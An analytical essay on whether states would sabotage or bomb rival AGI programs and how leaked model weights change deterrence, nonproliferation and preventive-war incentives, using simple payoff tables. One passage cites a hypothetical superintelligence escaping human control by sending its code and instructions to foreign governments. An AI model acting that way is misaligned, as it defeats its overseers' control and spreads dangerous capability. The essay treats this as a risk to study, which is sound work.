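A threat of sabotage can restrain a government that has a large data center to lose, but it does little against a terrorist group that runs a stolen model on rented servers. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang therefore combine that threat with nonproliferation, keeping AI that could serve as a weapon away from rogue actors.

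If nonproliferation fails and several states and groups obtain the weights of a leading model, states could still threaten one another's next big training runs, because those need data centers that an enemy can find. But the threat would be less convincing, since carrying it out would achieve less. In the model of several holders above, stopping a sole rival for two periods gains 1.5, while stopping one of two holders gains 0.7 and stopping one of three gains 0.4. A cyberattack that lowers the saboteur's own payoff by 0.5 is therefore worth carrying out against one of two holders, but not against one of three.

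The leak also makes it less necessary to threaten a rival's data centers. A bid for dominance succeeds only if the bidder gets ahead of everyone else, which is harder when several others start from the same model. But the danger from terrorists would be as great as the three feared, and threatening data centers would not reduce it.

Deterrence by sabotage can also conflict with nonproliferation. Saboteurs have to know what the target is doing. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, argues that the United States probably cannot secure its AI projects well enough to keep China from following their technical progress. That helps deterrence, because China would know when to act. But a spy who can follow the work may also be able to copy it, and security tight enough to prevent copying would leave each side unsure of the other's progress.

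Some critics doubt the threat of a strike even when there is only one rival. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. It also casts doubt on whether intelligence would be reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious level of progress at which to attack. A supporter of MAIM could answer that a saboteur needs to reach only the few sites that host the largest training runs. That is a reasonable answer for a single program, but after a leak the saboteur would have to find and watch such sites in several countries.

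### A scenario exercise and the headlines about it

Jacob Stokes, a national security official in the Obama administration, now works at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, which published his *Superpowers and AGI* in August 2026. Within two weeks, the press had portrayed it as a call for war. *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* (Collins, 2026) presented the bombing in its headline as Stokes's own advice. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) had a more careful headline but opened with a joke about bombing the data centers "to smithereens".

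Stokes recommends that officials use a scenario exercise to work out at what point, and by what means, Washington might try to keep China from building AGI. None of his nine recommendations is to attack, but he wants the government to study diplomacy, espionage, cyberattacks and military strikes, including strikes before China has AGI. Agencies would work out what intelligence they would need, which sites they would hit and how likely a general war would be. According to the French article *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, he calls strikes the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war. He is less worried about cyberattacks, which he thinks might not provoke large-scale retaliation.

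Stokes wants the government to consider strikes, but he does not call for carrying them out. He also makes no forecast about AGI, although Wilkins describes him as assuming it is inevitable. He asks what the two governments would do if AGI existed or were imminent, and he adds that the first to build it would not automatically dominate the other.

Preparing for a strike can still do harm. William Hartung, an American arms analyst, objected that attacking data centers because of how China might later use them would be reckless and could start a war between two nuclear powers. His objection to attacking over possible future use applies to nearly every preventive war.

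Stokes describes the choices in four phases: both states are pursuing AGI, one is close to it, one has it, or both have it. No phase includes a third state with a copy. He warns that the phases may be hard to tell apart if nobody can observe when AGI arrives. A leak would make this even harder, because a state might have AGI without having built it.

He takes copying more seriously in another recommendation, that the United States be ready to reverse engineer or steal AGI if China gets it first. Doing so would end China's lead without a war and would probably be cheaper than bombing. But if American spies could copy a Chinese system, other countries' spies might too, and China would then be only one of several holders. A strike could also destroy the system that American spies were trying to copy, so the government would have to choose one plan or copy the system before striking.

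A scenario exercise would be a good way to examine these problems. RAND already runs similar ones. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes the "Day After AGI" exercises, in which participants discuss a national crisis with a simulated national security adviser. An exercise on striking China could add a team that plays a third state with a copied model. The organizers could then ask the American team what it expects the world to look like two years after a successful strike.

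### War to keep a monopoly

Stokes imagines the United States trying to stop China from getting AGI first. Burdette and Demelash think a war to preserve a monopoly on AGI is more likely than a war to prevent one, though still improbable.

The effect of a leak on this motive depends on who receives the copy. Suppose that a state has a monopoly, and that its main rival would have a 5 percent chance of catching up in each period without help and a 20 percent chance with a copy. In the model of several holders, the state with the monopoly would gain this much by removing the rival for good:

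| Who has a copy | Rival's chance per period | Others' combined chance | Gain from removing the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 5% | 0% | 9.7 |
| Only the rival | 20% | 0% | 15.8 |
| The rival and some weak holders | 20% | 5% | 6.7 |
| The rival and one equally strong holder | 20% | 20% | 1.6 |

A theft by the rival alone makes war more tempting, because one strike could still save the leader's endangered monopoly. If an equally strong state also gets a copy, a strike that costs 3 is no longer worthwhile. The most dangerous time may therefore be between the leader discovering the theft and learning that others have copies. An intelligence agency that reports the theft without looking for other copies could push its government toward a pointless war.

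AGI might also reduce a state's losses from fighting. If the leader lost 1 instead of 3 in each strike, it could gain from attacking as many as eighteen holders instead of six. A leader with a large military advantage might therefore respond to a leak by attacking more states, though every strike would have to succeed. Such low losses would be very unlikely against a country with nuclear weapons.

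The leader's poor security gives states that are behind a reason not to attack it, as long as they can keep copying its models. Karl Mueller, in his chapter for Perry World House and RAND, suggests that China might choose to be a "fast follower", letting American companies reach AGI first and concentrating on espionage and on putting the technology to use. It might then see an attack on American AI as counterproductive. Such an attack would damage its own source of new models.

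This reason would disappear if the leader closed the leak. A follower that has just lost access and expects the leader to move out of reach has more to fear from waiting, and it also has less to lose if it attacks. Better security may still be worthwhile, but it could make the following months more dangerous.

### How much nuclear weapons limit the shift

These calculations all assume that AGI would greatly change what one state can do to another. James Fearon doubts this for nuclear-armed states. In his chapter for Perry World House and RAND, he argues that such a state can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army, and that AGI is unlikely to take this ability away.

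Fearon's example is North Korea. It has a tiny economy and about 7 percent as many people as the United States, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. It has not disarmed despite the enormous American advantage in soldiers, tanks and warheads. Fearon sees no reason why an invasion would become much safer if AGI made the United States several times richer.

To escape this situation, a state would need either a surprise attack that destroyed all of an enemy's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defense against them. An attack would have to find submarines, mobile launchers and hidden stores at almost the same moment, using thousands of parts that nobody can test together in advance. An attacker with an independent 99 percent chance of destroying each of 200 weapons would destroy them all only 13 percent of the time. At 99.9 percent per weapon, at least one would still survive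 in 18 percent of attacks. The targeted state can also add decoys. To get around even a perfect missile defense, it could use missiles that change course or smuggle small bombs into the attacker's cities.

If Fearon is right, AGI would shift little power between nuclear states, while a war could destroy several of their cities. Preventive war would then fail the condition in Bas and Coe's model, which requires the shift in power to be large relative to the damage from war. Striking China would therefore be a mistake even if China were the only rival that could have AGI, and a leak would add a second reason against it.

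Fearon's argument applies less to states without nuclear weapons. He accepts that AGI could help an army take territory from such a state, or take disputed territory that a nuclear power does not consider vital. It could, for example, help China disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. After a leak, an actor with the capability but no nuclear weapons would also be the least dangerous to bomb, much as Iraq and Syria were. A government under pressure to act might choose that target even though a stronger actor was more likely to catch up.

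CNAS lists several ways besides new weapons that AGI could shift power, including faster economic growth and influence over what people around the world read and hear. Nuclear weapons do little to protect a country's markets or alliances. Losing them might matter a great deal to a leading power, but it is hard to believe that a government would risk nuclear war mainly to prevent that.

Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that nobody can yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. They compare people speculating about what a superintelligence could do to a nuclear deterrent with gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

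Uncertainty about what AGI could do is a fair reason to avoid overconfidence, but it does not support striking one rival. Fearon points out that if people may imagine any power for AGI that physics allows, the only rational policy is to destroy all work on it everywhere, including in their own country. That reasoning gives no grounds for singling out China, especially when other states have the same model weights.

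Fearon is more worried about individuals and small groups who might use AI to make biological or chemical weapons, or to spread distrust through a society. A strike on a government's data centers would not reach people who already have a suitable model. He thinks the United States and China may share an interest in limiting this danger, but expects cooperation to be hard because the same research has large benefits.

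### What leaders believe about the race

A government could launch a strike even if it would be useless. Mueller argues in his chapter for Perry World House and RAND that peace depends less on what AGI can do than on what leaders expect it to do. In 2025 he did not expect AGI before the 2030s, and thought that economies and armed forces would need more than a few years to absorb it. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues reported that many people expected AGI within a decade and that a few thought it had already arrived. Two governments could look at the same evidence and disagree by ten years about how long they had to act.

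The newsletter Import AI concluded from RAND's research on preventive attack that if the danger of war is greatest when leaders believe in powerful AI, experts who explain AI's potential to them may make war more likely. The newsletter also acknowledges that few people would want governments to remain ignorant. One answer is to tell leaders about the technology's spread and its power at the same time. A president who hears only that AGI could decide the balance of power has a reason to attack. That reason is weaker if the same briefing explains that several other states could soon build on the same model.

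Chinese leaders may be less tempted to race for superintelligence than American leaders assume. IAPS notes that influential people in China seem more likely than those in the United States to doubt that today's kind of language model will lead to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues do not see China publicly acting as if it were racing to build it first. They cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who attributes the claim that there is such a race almost entirely to people connected with the United States. But they add that China may feel compelled to race if the claim becomes widely accepted.

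News coverage can feed these beliefs. On September 4, 2026, the Chinese news site Guancha said in a headline that an American think tank had proposed attacking Chinese data centers. Chinese officials can read Stokes's original, but they may still wonder why Washington would rehearse a strike it does not intend to carry out.

Mueller describes three ways a potential target can try to change an attacker's expectations: protecting its AI program, threatening retaliation and offering rewards for restraint. Protection includes spare capacity, some of it in allied countries, so that no single attack would be decisive. A leak provides one kind of unplanned spare capacity, and a target could go further by giving its weights to an ally. In the model of several holders, the gain from striking a sole rival falls from 15.8 to 1.6 if that rival shares its position with one equally capable ally. But the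 target would give up its chance of being the only country to catch up, and it would have to trust the ally.

This kind of protection is weakest against low-cost attacks. Mueller points out that even a tiny chance of success can make an attack worth trying if it costs almost nothing. In the model, stopping one of ten holders for two periods still gains 0.03, so a cyberattack that costs less than that remains worthwhile. A leak may therefore discourage bombing but leave states with good reason to keep sabotaging one another. Sabotage can escalate, especially if the target blames the wrong country.

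### A front-runner that pulls away

The best case for striking despite a leak is that AI may speed up its own development. A leaked model stays as it was on the day of the leak. If the front-runner's AI does more and more of the research behind its successors, everyone who holds the old copy may fall too far behind to matter, leaving the front-runner as the only state worth stopping once again.

Rapid technological progress driven by AI is no longer a remote possibility. Rendall and colleagues suggest that its early stages may already be visible, since AI coding agents now play a crucial part in building AI. They cite William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who think AI is likely to produce a century's worth of technological progress within a decade if it keeps growing without an agreement to slow down. Skeptics answer that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production before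 they change anything.

A simple calculation shows how far a holder of the leaked model could fall behind as research accelerates. Suppose the front-runner's research pace doubles every six months after the leak. The holder starts with the same AI model. At the same level of capability, it gets as much help from AI as the front-runner did, but it has less compute and works at a quarter of the pace. The table gives the gap between them in years of research at the pace on the day of the leak.

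| Time since the leak | Gap if AI does not speed up research | Gap if the pace doubles every six months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.4 years | 0.6 years |
| 1 year | 0.8 years | 1.9 years |
| 2 years | 1.5 years | 10.1 years |

In both cases, the holder is 18 months behind after two years, because it has only just reached the point where the front-runner was after six months. But with acceleration, the front-runner does nearly seven times as much research in those 18 months, so a lead of the same length can bring a much larger advantage.

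If someone destroys the front-runner's program two years after the leak, the holder needs eight years from the leak to get as far, so the strike delays anything better than that program had reached by six years. In general, a strike t years after the leak gains t(1/q − 1) years, where q is the holder's pace as a share of the front-runner's. This is a far better result than the earlier models gave for striking one of several equal holders.

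The argument depends heavily on q, the other holders' pace as a fraction of the front-runner's, and evidence from 2026 suggests that q is well above a quarter. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months, one month more than in an October 2025 estimate. If the gap grows by one month a year, q is eleven-twelfths, and a strike after two years would gain about two months. If the gap grew from four months to nine in a single year, as some fear for Chinese models, q would be seven-twelfths and the same strike would gain 17 months.

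These estimates could be too high for two reasons. Developers may keep their strongest models private, so the true gap may be growing faster than it appears, and holders keep up partly by learning from the front-runner. Anthropic attributes the closeness of Chinese models to the companies' talent, loopholes in American export controls and large-scale distillation. Anthropic competes with those companies, but if it is largely right, their pace would fall once the front-runner stopped releasing models they could copy. The record so far does not show a front-runner widening its lead over everyone, but one might still do so after closing its leaks.

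Even if a front-runner does pull away, the argument gives it no reason to attack, because the other holders are already falling behind and their old copies become less useful every month. The states that are losing have the motive to strike. Because the United States leads in compute and models, the argument currently gives China a better reason to attack the United States than the reverse. Stokes avoids this difficulty by supposing that China makes a surprise breakthrough, which is possible but would have to overcome China's large disadvantage in compute.

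A state that wanted to stop a runaway rival would also have very little time. In the table, the gap grows more than fivefold between the first and second years, so a government that spends a year confirming its intelligence faces a much stronger opponent. Acting early risks a war over progress that might have slowed on its own. The target would probably also have nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues point out that even a government willing to accept that risk might be unable to eliminate the rival's program.

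A further leak could also undo the result of a strike. If spies copied the front-runner's latest model just before the attack, whoever held the copy would start again from almost the same point. Rendall and colleagues quote Lukas Gloor, who suggests that a superintelligence trying to escape human control could send its source code and engineering instructions to foreign governments with little to lose. A strike that came too late could give it a reason to do so. In the longer run, Rendall and colleagues expect better methods to let people develop superintelligence on widely available hardware, and they cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programs in 37 countries.

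The case for striking an AI front-runner is sound only if the rival is far ahead, nobody has copied its recent work, and the attacker finds this out in time and survives the retaliation. If AI begins to improve itself very quickly, a government may believe that all these conditions hold when it can confirm only that the rival is far ahead.

### Preparing without choosing a target

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States prepare to survive the transition to AGI, whatever course it takes, rather than try to win the race or slow it. The country would make its AI industry harder to cripple and develop ways to counter an enemy's new AI weapons. The idea comes from the Cold War, when the nuclear rivalry became more stable as each superpower grew confident that its forces could survive a first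 strike.

Such preparations do not require finding out who has a copy or going to war with them. With ten equally dangerous holders, a defense that makes every attack a tenth less harmful achieves as much as removing one holder. Defense compares better as the number of holders grows, because removing one of twenty reduces the expected harm by only 5 percent. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, similarly wants to make resilience and risk management central to national AI strategy.

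Mueller acknowledges in his chapter for Perry World House and RAND that a country pays most of the cost of defense in advance, and that an enemy can look for whatever is left unprotected. Some dangers, such as a new disease, may be much easier to create than to stop. A country that can survive an attack on its data centers may also feel freer to race ahead on AI, which would worry its rivals and weaken the deterrence that MAIM relies on.

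Defense also does little about the risk that developers lose control of their own systems. Rendall and colleagues count this as the third danger of an AI race, after being overtaken and starting a war. A strike would at most keep a state from being overtaken, and it risks starting a war. Rendall and colleagues want the United States and China to work together on AI safety. They think this research could succeed even if broader agreements fail, because it would make whoever builds superintelligence first more likely to know how to control it.

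According to CNAS, the American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. The two governments could use that channel to share safety research, but after a leak they would also have to get the results to developers in other countries, including some they would rather not help.
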